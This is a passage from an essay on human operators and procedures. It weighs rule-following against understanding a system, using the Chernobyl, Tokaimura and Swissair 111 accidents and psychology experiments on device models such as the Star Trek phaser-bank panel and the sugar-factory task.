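Wentworth also worked out conditions under which the best regulator must contain a model. Suppose a caretaker checks the weather in the morning, writes the shortest note she can, and acts in the evening using only that note. If her one job is to set the boiler, the word "high" is enough. But if she learns only in the evening which of many jobs the owner wants done, and any difference in the weather could matter to at least one of them, her note has to preserve everything she learned about the weather. Wentworth proves that the shortest adequate note in this case is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the possible states of the system, given what she saw.

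A person who will face only one known task can store the answer, but someone who might face many different tasks does better to store a picture of the system. This is the closest the mathematics comes to supporting the case for understanding. However, the proof concerns an ideal decision-maker that is penalized for using more memory, and real operators are neither ideal nor limited in quite that way.

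Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem differently. Their agent has an internal state, takes actions and receives sensor readings, which may cover only part of its surroundings. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good, for instance those in which a thermostat's room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

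For each state *x* of the agent, the observer can list the environment states *y* that R pairs with it: ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}. The observer then treats this list as what the agent "believes" about its environment. Virgo and colleagues prove that the list always changes as a consistent reasoner's beliefs would. With each new reading, the list may become vaguer than necessary, but it never excludes a possibility that the earlier list and the reading leave open. An observer can therefore interpret any good regulator as having a model.

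Even a doorstop can be said to have a model in this sense. It has only one state, so its supposed belief, that the door is in a position a doorstop can handle, never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs shift with every clue. Conant and Ashby had concluded that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not think that follows.

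### Chernobyl

The theorem does not settle whether an operator needs to understand the rule or only follow it. Two nuclear accidents are more directly relevant to that question, because in both, people broke rules without knowing what the rules were for.

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. That summer Soviet scientists blamed the operators, and an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) largely accepted their account. The group revised its view in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which also reprints the findings of a later Soviet commission.

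The rule that matters most concerned the reactor's control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. Operators raised the power by pulling rods out. The *operating reactivity margin* was roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue if the margin fell below 26 rods, and had to shut the reactor down if it fell below 15.

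The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International reports that these limits followed an accident at a Leningrad reactor in 1975, and that staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the limits were meant to help operators control how power was distributed through the core. That was one reason for them, because the core was so large that different parts could behave almost like separate reactors. But the margin mattered much more for two other reasons.

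One was that in this type of reactor, more steam in the cooling water could speed up the reaction, which made more heat and therefore more steam. With few rods in the core, this effect grew strong enough to overwhelm the effects that held the power down. The other was the design of the rods, each of which had a length of graphite hanging below its absorbing part. When a fully raised rod began to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in. Calculations made after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown would strongly reduce the reaction from the start with a margin of about 30 rods, but would speed it up for the first eight seconds with a margin of seven.

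On the night of the accident, the crew were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The test called for a reactor power of 700 megawatts, but the power had dropped to 30 and they could raise it only to 200. They went ahead at that level with almost all the rods raised. The margin, calculated afterwards, was eight rods. The test began at 1:23:04, and thirty-six seconds later an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button. The commission could not establish why. By its account, the power multiplied several tens of times in about five seconds. The IAEA is not certain what started the surge, but considers the descent of the rods probably decisive.

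The crew had little indication that the margin was essential to safety. The plant's operating procedures did not list it among the important parameters, and the section on planned shutdowns did not mention it. The control room had no gauge or alarm for it. A computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it, and the IAEA thinks the operator probably did not know its value during the critical part of the test.

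Engineers had already detected the graphite effect in late 1983, while starting up a reactor in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4 itself. The chief designer informed the other plants and promised limits on how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but nobody imposed them. According to the commission, the designers never warned the staff how dangerous these characteristics could be, and nobody told the people running such reactors the real causes of the Leningrad accident. The designers themselves had no calculations of how steam affected the reaction below half power, and the commission suspects that they never worked out how bad the consequences of the flaws could be.

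### Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999, three workers at a small fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a uranium solution for an experimental reactor called Joyo. The solution loses most of its neutrons through its surface if there is only a little of it or if its container is thin enough. When there is enough solution in a compact vessel, enough neutrons stay inside and split more atoms to start a chain reaction, which engineers call *criticality*.

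The approved process guarded against a chain reaction. Workers were to dissolve uranium powder in one tank and pass the solution through a buffer tank before it reached the precipitation tank. NSTA, an American association of science teachers, explains that the buffer tank was tall and narrow so that no chain reaction could start in it. The process also limited the amount of uranium to 2.4 kilograms.

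JCO, the company that ran the plant, had already rewritten the process to save time. In its manual, it told workers to dissolve the powder in steel buckets. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura*, two managers approved such changes but did not submit them to the regulators, because the company knew the regulators would reject them. The workers then took their own shortcut, skipping the buffer tank and pouring the solution from the buckets straight into the precipitation tank, which was about 45 centimetres across and 66 high. By the seventh bucket, the tank held some 16 kilograms of uranium, and a chain reaction began. The authorities told about 310,000 people to stay indoors. Two of the three workers later died from the radiation.

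The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, agreed with Japanese investigators that the accident had three root causes: inadequate training and qualification, weak regulation, and a poor safety culture at the plant. The World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* notes that this was JCO's first batch for Joyo in three years and that the company had set no proper training requirements for the job. The trade journal Modern Power Systems reports that only one of the three workers had operated the plant before, that none appears to have had any training in criticality, and that one reportedly did not know what the word meant.

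### Should they have obeyed, or should they have known why?

Anyone who favours fixed steps can point out that following the procedure would have been enough at Tokaimura. A worker who kept to 2.4 kilograms would have been safe without knowing anything about neutrons. At Chernobyl, the crew could have stopped when they failed to reach the test's prescribed power, and following a rule to do so requires no knowledge of physics. Although the IAEA had become more sympathetic to the crew, it still found their changes to the test the most reprehensible thing they did, and held that they should have stopped while others reviewed any change.

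What counted as following the rules at Chernobyl is less clear than this suggests. The 1986 account accused the operators of breaking a ban on running below 700 megawatts, but no such ban existed. It also blamed them for switching off the emergency cooling, which the chief engineer had authorised, and for blocking an automatic shutdown that the procedures required them to block at low power. Even the 15-rod limit was a poor guide to safety, because it didn't account for where the rods were in the core. The authorities doubled it to 30 after the accident. Operators who followed every rule in force would have been much safer than the crew were, but they would still have depended on people who did not fully understand the reactor.

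The other reading concerns motive. Letting the margin drop for an hour to finish a test seems a small risk to someone who thinks the margin exists to even out the power in a reactor that is about to shut down anyway, but not to someone who knows that it determines whether the shutdown button works. The staff had also run below 15 rods for more than six hours the previous day without harm. The commission assumes that they did so deliberately, although it notes that the figure was unreliable because the computer was leaving out 12 of the rods. At Tokaimura the workers had watched managers replace an approved step with buckets, and they had no way to tell that skipping the next tank was a different kind of shortcut.

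Nobody can test whether better-informed people would have prevented either accident. The IAEA lists poor understanding of the plant and insufficient respect for its rules as separate contributors at Chernobyl, so its findings can support the case for either understanding the system or following procedures. In *How it was*, Dyatlov (1991) blames the accident entirely on the reactor's design. He was the senior officer that night and went to prison for four years.

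Knowing about a danger does not guarantee that people will act on it. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor knew about the rods for more than two years and left them as they were. But I find the second reading more convincing for Tokaimura than for Chernobyl. The Chernobyl operators were trying to finish a test under difficult conditions, while the three workers at Tokaimura were not, and it is hard to imagine them pouring in the seventh bucket if they had known what it could do.

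They would have needed only a very simple device model, which one sentence on the tank could have given them by saying that more than 2.4 kilograms inside can start a chain reaction. A similar sentence could have gone beside the shutdown button at Chernobyl. This kind of understanding is easy to provide and fits on a card, but whoever writes the card, like the landlord, can include only the dangers they know about.

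Deeper knowledge might have helped the Chernobyl crew even without a warning about the graphite. A control rod at the edge of the core has to travel some way before it absorbs many neutrons, so a reactor with nearly all its rods fully raised cannot shut down quickly, however well the rods are made. An operator could work this out from a general understanding of how control rods stop a reaction. The IAEA thought that avoiding such a state should be second nature to any responsible operating staff.

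## The case for judgement in applying procedures

Even with the landlord's card and the neighbour's knowledge of valves, the tenant will at some point have to decide for herself whether the steps apply. Suppose the card has a rule against lighting the boiler if the cellar smells of gas, and one evening she notices a faint smell that could be gas or fresh paint. The landlord could add a line on telling the two apart, but she would still have to judge whether the smell matched his description, and a further line about that would raise the same problem.

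People who put judgement first think that skilled work is full of decisions about how to apply procedures. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) sets out this view by contrasting two models of what a procedure is.

| | Procedures as rules | Procedures as resources for action |
|---|---|---|
| What a procedure is | The best thought-out, and so the safest, way to do a job | A help in doing the job, which cannot cover every circumstance |
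| What it takes to apply one | Mostly simple if-then thinking | Often substantial thought and skill |
| Where safety comes from | People following procedures | People judging when and how to adapt them |
| How an organisation gets safer | It teaches the procedures and makes sure people follow them | It finds out why practice differs from the procedures, and trains people to adapt |

Dekker illustrates the second model with the checklist that airline pilots run before landing. Most of the items are mechanical, such as lowering the wheels and setting the flaps, and engineers could automate them. Yet in 2003 no before-landing checklist was fully automatic. Dekker argues that this is because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities, so somebody has to fit the items around the landing in progress. This takes only modest judgement, since the pilots still complete every item. More contentiously,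 Dekker claims that safety sometimes depends on people changing or abandoning steps.

### Dekker's evidence

In a work-to-rule dispute, staff put pressure on their employer by following every rule exactly, which slows or stops the work. Dekker infers that people often cannot follow all the rules and still get the job done. That seems right, but the disputes are not evidence that strict compliance makes work less safe, because a slow workplace may still be a safe one.

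Aircraft mechanics face a similar conflict. They may lack the right tool or part, or have half an hour to prepare an aircraft with many faults for its next flight. They improvise, teach one another their methods and keep unofficial notes. According to Dekker, supervisors take a mechanic's signature to mean that he followed the procedure, while mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite the obstacles. The mechanics regard their improvising as expertise, though an outsider would see it as routine rule-breaking. As long as the aircraft keep flying safely, supervisors have no reason to look into how the work was done. Dekker warns, however, that each shortcut that does no harm can become the new norm, so that the next departure from the procedure again seems small.

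Dekker's boldest example is the flight deck of a naval aircraft carrier. When heavier and more capable aircraft arrived, crews had no books on how to fit them into existing routines and could practise only at sea. They wrote little down, and practice varied between ships, yet carriers have a remarkable safety record for such dangerous work. Dekker describes this as work "without procedures altogether", but that goes too far if a procedure can be memorised instead of written down, like the Tukanoan women's method for preparing manioc. The carrier crews had routines, which they developed through practice rather than received from an office.

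Dekker also cites a case in which following a rule may have killed people. In August 1949 a wildfire overtook a crew of firefighters in Mann Gulch, Montana, and thirteen men died. Dekker says the dead were the ones who stuck to their organisation's rule about carrying their tools everywhere. But the account he relied on, by the organisational theorist Karl Weick, also says that the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had told the men to drop their tools. Dodge then lit a second fire in the grass ahead, told the men to lie down in the patch it had burnt, and survived there himself while the main fire passed. None of the men joined him, and only two of them outran the fire. Dodge's escape shows the value of improvisation, but the case is a poor example of obedience killing people, because the men who died had ignored an order that would probably have saved them.

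### Counting violations

Dekker also questions the evidence that deviating from procedures causes accidents. He cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that listed pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. He objects that such studies cover only flights that ended in accidents, so they cannot show whether pilots deviate just as often on flights that end safely.

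Someone who studies only crashes cannot tell whether deviating from procedure makes a crash more likely. Suppose that 100 flights in a million crash, and that the pilots deviated from procedure on 80 of those 100. If pilots deviate on 80% of all flights, then 80 of the 800,000 flights with a deviation crashed, as did 20 of the 200,000 without one. Both rates are one in 10,000, so deviating made no difference. If pilots deviate on only 20% of all flights, the crash rate is one in 2,500 with a deviation and one in 40,000 without, a sixteenfold difference.

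Dekker believes that deviations are proportionally as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. He cites earlier work for this but gives no figures. His objection is fair against a simple count of violations, but weaker against an investigation that traces how a violation caused an accident. We can see what exceeding the uranium limit did at Tokaimura without knowing how often other workers exceed such a limit. Dekker's own cases are open to the same objection. He uses Mann Gulch, where people died, but does not count the occasions when following a procedure saved lives.

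### The double bind

An operator who suspects that a procedure does not fit the situation risks people getting hurt whether or not she follows it. Investigators may blame her for being inflexible if she follows it and it is wrong, or for breaking the rules if she departs from it and her own plan fails. Dekker calls this a double bind. He argues that pressure to comply does not remove it, because such pressure only makes people demand more evidence before they adapt.

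A simple calculation illustrates the point. Let *p* be the probability that the steps do not fit, *A* the harm from following steps that do not fit, and *B* the harm from abandoning steps that do. Departing from the procedure is the better choice when *pA* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

*p* > *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If the two harms are equal, she should depart once she is more than 50% sure that the steps do not fit. Now suppose her employer threatens to sack anyone who departs wrongly, which doubles *B* from her point of view. She will wait until she is 67% sure. She will make fewer rash departures, but she will also stick with bad steps more often. Gathering the extra evidence takes time too, and she may not have any. (The formula is generous to improvisers, because it assumes that a departure works whenever the steps do not fit. In practice, an operator may be right that the procedure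 is wrong and still choose something worse.)

People can reduce both kinds of error only by getting better at telling the two situations apart. Dekker therefore wants organisations to train people in adapting, though he concedes that how to do this "remains elusive". His most concrete example comes from a researcher named Goteman, who noticed that pilots under pressure drop some tasks earlier than others. Goteman's proposal that airlines decide which tasks pilots should drop first, and train them accordingly, is sensible but amounts to another procedure.

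### Swissair 111

Dekker's main illustration of the double bind is Swissair Flight 111, which left New York for Geneva on 2 September 1998. The pilots smelled something odd, saw smoke and turned towards Halifax, Nova Scotia. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board.

Dekker's account of the cockpit comes from a January 1999 article in the *Wall Street Journal*. In this version, each pilot represented one of the two models. The co-pilot favoured a rapid descent and suggested dumping fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the smoke checklists and delayed the decision about fuel. Dekker concluded that rote rule-following had become increasingly irrelevant to what was happening to the aircraft.

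His journal accepted the paper in January 2003, before the Transportation Safety Board of Canada authorised the release of its findings on 27 March, so he wrote without them. The board's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003* describes the pilots rather differently. The captain had told the co-pilot to descend immediately. His later remark about not going too fast probably referred to airspeed rather than rate of descent, and the aircraft was soon coming down at about 4,000 feet a minute. The two men agreed to dump fuel, and when the co-pilot asked whether they should turn south to do it or land, they chose to turn south.

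The captain does not seem to have followed checklists rigidly. The recorders show no sign that the crew completed any item on the checklist for air conditioning smoke, although the recorders would not have captured the first item. The first recorded action from the other smoke checklist came 13 minutes after the smell. The captain was also an instructor, and before smoke training exercises he made students explain the steps and consequences of using the smoke selector.

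Investigators also examined whether an immediate descent could have saved the aircraft. In the manufacturer's simulation, an emergency descent from cruising height to a complete stop took 13 minutes and 8 seconds. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Associated links (A98H0003)*, a technical annex, combined the simulated descent with the recorded winds to find the earliest possible landing. The best moment to begin the descent was three seconds after the pilots' first urgency call, more than a minute before they chose Halifax. *TSB Report on Swiss Air 111*, an online post quoting the investigators, describes where the aircraft would have been as its systems failed.

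| Time since first smell | What happened | Ideal emergency descent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 min 37 s | Pilots make urgency call | Descent begins 3 seconds later |
| 13 min 31 s | Autopilot disconnects and other failures follow | About 5 nautical miles from the runway |
| 15 min 3 s | Flight recorders stop | About 700 feet above the runway |
| 15 min 39 s | Aircraft still in the air | Crosses the start of the runway |
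| 20 min 40 s | Aircraft hits the sea | |

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* concludes that the crew could not have landed safely at Halifax even if they had headed there at the time of the urgency call. An earlier newspaper article, Koring's *Swissair* (2000), reported simulations in which the pilots might have landed if they had understood the danger and descended at once. The later finding is more authoritative, but the margin was narrow, because the aircraft stayed in the air for five minutes after the earliest possible landing time. The finding therefore depends on the investigators' judgement that the fire would have made a safe landing impossible by then. Comparing the two times also assumes that the fire would have spread at the same speed during a different descent.

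The weight limit would not have prevented a landing. The aircraft weighed 230 tonnes, and the manual allowed at most 218.4 tonnes for an overweight landing. But the manual also let the captain disregard that limit in a declared emergency, and with full flaps the runway was long enough, even with the usual safety margin. The rules allowed the crew to adapt, but the crew did not know they had an emergency.

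The example therefore does not show that following procedures killed the people on Flight 111. The pilots did use judgement, concluding that the smoke came from the air conditioning, which is not usually an immediate threat, and that a hurried night landing at an unfamiliar airport was the greater risk. They had no detector in the space where the fire was burning and probably did not know how much flammable material was there. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) argues that sensors and a means of putting out the fire would surely have allowed them to land.

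Dekker's description of the uncertainty still holds, since he acknowledged that the crew could not tell how badly damaged the aircraft was. But the case also shows a problem with his remedy, because training can make people confident in a judgement that will fail them in a real fire. In simulator exercises, the smoke typically cleared quickly after the pilots took the right actions.

### Changing the rules

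In 2013 Hale and Borys, in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and described a similar division between two views. In the first, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits that managers impose on operators, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In the second, rules are local and changeable, and operators are experts whose competence is largely the ability to adapt rules to the variety of real work. Hale and Borys tried to learn from both views, and proposed a framework in which organisations continually monitor and adapt their rules.

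If tenants find that thirty seconds is too short to keep the pilot alight in winter, for example, the landlord should find out and change the card. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes, who studied safety rules in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, quote Hale and Borys's advice to "stop bitching about the gap" between rules and practice and start closing it. Dekker had warned against trying to close the gap simply by telling people to comply, but an organisation can also rewrite the rule. The rewritten rule protects later operators more than the one who discovers the problem, who still has to decide what to do at the time.

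### Stopping as a third course

People who favour procedures reply that freedom to adapt also leads to deaths when operators lack the skill to use it. Dekker agrees, so he wants any leeway to come with training. But they can add that his double bind leaves out a third option, which is for an operator who doubts the steps to follow a stop rule.

Nuclear plants use stop rules in routine work. A worker who cannot perform a step as written, or who gets an unexpected result, has to stop, leave the equipment in a safe condition and call a supervisor. American plants also have a rule for some situations that the other rules do not cover. Under the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, if a plant fails to meet an operating limit and the rules provide no remedy, the crew must begin preparing for shutdown within an hour. They have seven hours to bring the reactor to hot standby and 37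 to reach cold shutdown. They do not need to diagnose the fault or invent a response to it. (The industry is less united about emergencies, where it holds three different views of how closely crews should follow procedures.)

Airlines have a similar rule for landings. If the aircraft is not at the right speed and properly set up by a certain height, often 1,000 feet above the airport, pilots must climb away and try again. The rule works well because pilots can check these conditions on their instruments and climbing away is normally safe.

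Swissair's guidance on smoke was a much weaker stop rule. Pilots were to land at the nearest emergency airport if smoke from an unknown source persisted, so they had to wait to see whether it did. The rule also did not clearly apply to a crew who thought they knew the source. The checklist for smoke of unknown origin listed landing last, after steps that typically took 20 to 30 minutes. Flight 111 crashed less than 21 minutes after the first smell. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada criticised several smoke checklists for failing to treat any amount of smoke as a serious fire threat. A rule to prepare for an emergency landing at the first sign of smoke would require much less diagnosis. The investigators calculated that it would not have saved Flight 111, but it might save a crew with a slower fire.

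Stop rules are much less useful when stopping is dangerous. An aircraft in flight has to land before it can stop, and even the ideal descent to Halifax would have taken about 13 minutes. Before take-off, pilots calculate a speed beyond which they should normally continue even if an engine fails, because they may no longer have enough runway to stop. This calculation sets in advance when the stop rule no longer applies. The Chernobyl operators had no such guidance about when an emergency shutdown could be dangerous. The firefighters at Mann Gulch had nowhere safe to stop until Dodge burnt a patch of grass.

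## Does knowing how a device works make people better at operating it?

To test whether knowing how a machine works helps people operate it, psychologists can teach the same steps to people who have never seen the machine, explain its inner workings to only half of them, and compare the two halves. Kieras and Bovair did this at the University of Arizona in the early 1980s, with funding from the US Navy.

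### The phaser bank

The machine was a small control panel with a power switch, a selector knob with three positions, two push buttons and four lights. A computer read the switch, knob and buttons and controlled which lights came on. The aim was always to make one of the lights flash.

Half of the 40 participants, the rote group, learned only how to do that. The other half, the model group, also learned a device model based on the television series *Star Trek*. In the model, the panel fired a starship's ray guns, called a "phaser bank". Power flowed from the ship to an energy booster, then to a main and a secondary accumulator, which stored it. The knob connected one accumulator to the phasers, and each accumulator had its own firing button. One light showed that the ship's power was on. Two others showed that the booster and the main accumulator were working and receiving power. The secondary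 accumulator had no light. The fourth light flashed when the phasers fired.

Everyone learned ten procedures. Two were for a working panel, one for each accumulator. To fire from the main accumulator, for example, the operator turned on the power, set the knob to main, pressed the main button, waited for the flashing to finish, returned the knob to neutral and switched off. The other eight procedures were for malfunctions. In some of these, the operator could still fire the phasers from the other accumulator, but in the rest the operator had to type the letter E to report a failure and then shut down. The table shows the five situations in which the computer asked for the main accumulator.

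| Situation | What has failed | Booster light | Main accumulator light | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | On | On | Fire from main |
| 3 | Booster | Off | Off | Report failure |
| 4 | Phaser bank | On | On | Report failure |
| 5 | Main accumulator | On | Off | Fire from secondary |
| 6 | Both accumulators | On | Off | Try secondary, then report failure |

Someone who knows the story can work out the last column from the others. Without it, the column is a list to memorise.

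The model group read the story, studied a diagram of the route the power took, and retook a quiz until they got every question right. Both groups then had the same training, in which the computer prompted them through each procedure until they could do it from memory three times in a row. They took one test immediately afterwards, a second in which they could shorten the procedures, and a third a week later, when 37 of the 40 participants returned.

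| | Model group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average training time per procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures, one week later | 78% | 71% |
| Short cuts taken one week later, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a procedure as taught | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

(The statistical test behind the 80% and 67% counted every trial separately, although each person supplied up to 48 of them. It therefore makes the gap look more certain than it is.)

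The short cuts existed because Kieras and Bovair had put needless steps into four of the procedures. For example, when the booster has failed, the lights show it as soon as the power is on, but the procedure still told people to set the knob and press the button. The model group took the short cut much more often. That is a benefit on a harmless panel where the steps really are needless, but the short cut that workers took at Tokaimura led to a fatal nuclear accident.

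The model group learned only three of the ten procedures significantly faster than the rote group. These were the very first procedure and the first two that required switching away from a dead accumulator. The rote group took two to three times as long to learn the two switching procedures. This makes sense because trying the other accumulator is obvious to someone who knows there are two.

In situation 4, the model didn't help. A week after training, only two of the 18 people in the model group got it right, against four of the 19 in the rote group. The phaser bank had failed, and the main accumulator's light was on. Anyone reasoning from the diagram could tell from the light that the main accumulator was fine, so the fault lay further along and the secondary accumulator could not help. Most people tried it anyway. They seem to have simplified the malfunction procedures to a rule of always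 trying the other accumulator before giving up. In Rasmussen's terms, people who could have worked from knowledge were working by rule. They may also have been unsure what the light meant, because many had at first got that wrong in the quiz.

The model group was also more likely to reason wrongly that the phasers could not fire and report a failure without pressing the button. This mistake made up 28% of their errors (about 49 trials), against 5% of the rote group's (about 15 trials). The rote group more often pressed a button with the knob in the wrong position.

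### What the explanation cost

The model group took an average of 1,141 seconds, or 19 minutes, to learn the story and pass the quiz. They then saved about 76 seconds on each procedure, or 760 seconds over all ten, so their training took over six minutes longer than the rote group's. If the saving had continued at the same rate, the two groups' total training times would have been equal after about 15 procedures.

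That estimate may overstate the benefit of the explanation. About four-fifths of the time saved came from the three procedures on which the groups differed significantly, and the model group was slightly slower on three others, so a similar eleventh procedure might have saved no time. But the estimate leaves out the time saved in later use. The model group took about 3.2 seconds less each time they operated the panel correctly. At that rate, they would make up the remaining six minutes after roughly 120 operations, or about six months for someone who uses the machine once every working day.

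The 19 minutes also make the comparison less fair. The rote group might have closed some of the gap if they had spent that time practising, but Kieras and Bovair did not test this.

### Working out the steps

In their second experiment, Kieras and Bovair asked ten new people, who had been taught no procedures, to work out how to make the light flash and to talk aloud as they went. Five had learned the *Star Trek* model and five had not.

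The model group found the main procedure in an average of 7.4 actions, where the minimum is seven. Four of the five people in the rote group first found the secondary procedure, which needs only five actions, and they tried 26 on average. After the experimenters introduced the malfunctions, the model group tried 9.2 actions per situation on the first run and the rote group tried 23.1. By its third and last run, the rote group averaged 8.2, about the same as the model group on its second. So people without a model arrived at the same procedures after far more trial and error, though three of the five ran out of time before the experimenters judged their performance stable.

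The two groups also differed in what they said aloud. People in the rote group worked from left to right or tried every combination. Some suspected that the machine failed on every second attempt, or that the experimenters were changing the rules. One said, "At this stage, I'd throw the machine out of the window." Nearly half of the rote group's button presses made no sense given the power's route, compared with about a tenth of the model group's. The model group also had reasons for its mistakes. For example, one man tried to fire before switching on the power, to see whether the accumulators still held a charge.

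Kieras and Bovair concluded that a device model helps because it lets people infer the steps. This would explain why the first group learned faster and why they remembered more, since someone who forgets a step can work it out again. If so, a model should be useless when the steps are obvious or have been practised until they are automatic, because people don't need to infer them. Kieras and Bovair added that experts usually know both the mechanism and a procedure for almost everything that happens. Experts may therefore hardly ever think about the mechanism, and their skill may not come from knowing it.

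If this explanation is right, only the part of a model that connects the controls to the result should matter. Kieras (1984) tested this in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* with 30 people, who again had to work out the steps. Only some learned which control sat on which power path, and only some people in each of these two groups got the *Star Trek* story. The table gives the average number of actions they tried.

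| | No story | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Did not learn the power paths | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Learned the power paths | 6.3 | 6.3 |

People who learned the power paths did equally well whether the diagram showed a phaser bank or a meaningless "pulser". The group with the story but no paths studied the physics of phasers, including dilithium crystals and collapsing energon rings, from a text about as long as the others, with its own diagram and quiz. They did not do reliably better than people who had learned nothing. This partly answers the worry about the extra 19 minutes, since a lesson of similar length did little good without the connections. But each of the two groups without the paths had only five people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Kieras also wrote a computer program that could work out the procedures from only the connections and some general rules about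 how power flows.

A later study of the same device did not find that a model helped. Staderman (2003), in *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, put the panel on a computer screen and compared five displays. One showed the panel alone. The others added a diagram of its workings, pointers to the next step, or a diagram that people could operate directly, with or without pointers. Staderman expected the panel with pointers to do best, but people who saw the panel alone were the fastest and made the fewest errors. Adding a diagram to a screen is different from teaching someone a model and checking that they have learned it, and a busier screen takes longer to read. Still, the result suggests that showing operators more of the system does not necessarily help them.

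### A calculator and a sugar factory

Frank Halasz and Thomas Moran ran a similar comparison on a real product in *Mental Models and Problem Solving in Using a Calculator* (1983). Users of their calculator enter the operation after the numbers, so to work out (2 + 3) × 4, they press 2, ENTER, 3, +, 4, ×. All participants learned key sequences for typical problems, and half also learned that the calculator keeps its numbers in a stack. Each new number goes on top, and an operation replaces the top two with their result.

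The two groups did about equally well on routine problems, but the people who knew about the stack did better on problems that called for something new. To calculate 2 × (3 + 4), for example, someone who pictures the stack can see that the 2 will stay at the bottom while the 3 and 4 are added, so the keys are 2, ENTER, 3, ENTER, 4, +, ×. Someone who has learned only key sequences has to find one that fits or guess.

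Halasz and Moran's result for routine work is less favourable to models than Kieras and Bovair's. The tasks may explain the difference. A model helps people keep apart ten similar procedures on a panel labelled with abbreviations, but they can remember a few calculator routines without one. In both studies the model helped most when people had to work out a method for themselves.

Neither study shows that people need to be able to explain a system in order to control it. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent, two Oxford psychologists, asked people to run an imaginary sugar factory on a computer. On each turn the manager chose a workforce of between 100 and 1,200, and the computer gave the resulting output, between 1,000 and 12,000 tons. The target was 9,000 tons. The computer used this rule, which the manager never saw:

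P′ = 2W − P + e

Here P′ is the new output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, P is the previous output, and *e* is a chance element of −1, 0 or 1.

Suppose that the factory has just produced 6,000 tons, the target is 9,000, and there is no random variation. The manager wants more sugar and hires 900 workers. The new output is 2 × 9 − 6 = 12, or 12,000 tons, which is far too much. She keeps the 900 workers to see if output settles, but the next output is 2 × 9 − 12 = 6, or 6,000 tons again. If she goes on waiting, output will alternate between the two. To hit the target, she should choose a workforce, in hundreds, about halfway between the last output and the target, in thousands of tons. After 12,000 tons she should hire 1,000 or 1,100 people, which would give 8,000 or 10,000 tons. Either counted as a success, because Berry and Broadbent allowed an error of 1,000 tons.

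Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, measured how well people controlled complex systems and how well they answered written questions about them afterwards. Practice improved control but had no effect on the answers. Verbal instruction improved the answers, but it improved control only when people also had to talk through what they were doing while they worked. Talking through the task without instruction improved neither.

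The first two findings seem to weaken the case for teaching operators how a system works, since people learned to run the factory without being able to say how, and an explanation only taught them to pass a test. The third suggests that the explanation contained something useful, but that people did not apply it until they had to relate it to each decision. Kieras and Bovair's participants may have found it easier to apply what they were taught because their model was about the controls in front of them.

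Later researchers doubted that the questionnaires measured what people knew. In some of these experiments, the people who controlled the system best gave the worst answers, as if the two kinds of learning worked against each other. *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers a more mundane explanation for this pattern, which Berry had helped discover. A good manager quickly gets the output close to 9,000 tons and keeps it there, so she never sees what 300 workers would do after a turn of 4,000 tons. A bad manager's output varies widely, so he sees many more situations. If the questionnaire then asks about 300 workers and 4,000 tons, the bad manager is more likely to know the answer. Their experiments supported this explanation, though only under certain conditions.

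The questions may also have missed the knowledge that people were using. *Synthetic grammar learning* covers a different task, in which people learn to recognise strings of letters that follow hidden rules. It argues that researchers should work out what kind of knowledge people use to do the task before asking whether they are aware of it. Learners may be relying on fragments of the strings rather than on the rules the researcher has in mind. Similarly, someone managing the sugar factory could remember that 900 workers was a good choice after 9,000 tons, along with several more such cases, without knowing anything like an equation.

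These criticisms make it doubtful that the managers' skill was wholly unconscious. They are less able to explain why telling people about the system improved their answers to questions but not their control of it. That result is the bigger problem for training courses that end in a written exam.

### Experts and real equipment

Experiments with *Star Trek* control panels and simulated sugar factories leave out most of what an operator knows about real machines. In *How Experts and Nonexperts Operate Electronic Equipment from Instructions*, Kieras, Tibbits and Bovair (1984) gave 40 men six real devices, from a portable radio to a stimulator used in physiology laboratories. About half the men were experts, typically with several years as military electronics technicians. The experts were about a third faster overall. Previous experience with the particular device improved speed by nearly as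 much, 30%.

Half of the men had to read every instruction, one step at a time. The rest had a menu and could skip whatever they thought they knew. The menu helped the experts on five of the six devices. On the sixth, the stimulator, which was complicated and new to nearly everyone, the experts with the menu did substantially worse than those who had to read every step. One expert plugged a light into the wrong socket and then spent a long time adjusting the controls to make it come on. He knew roughly what such a device should do and relied too much on that general knowledge.

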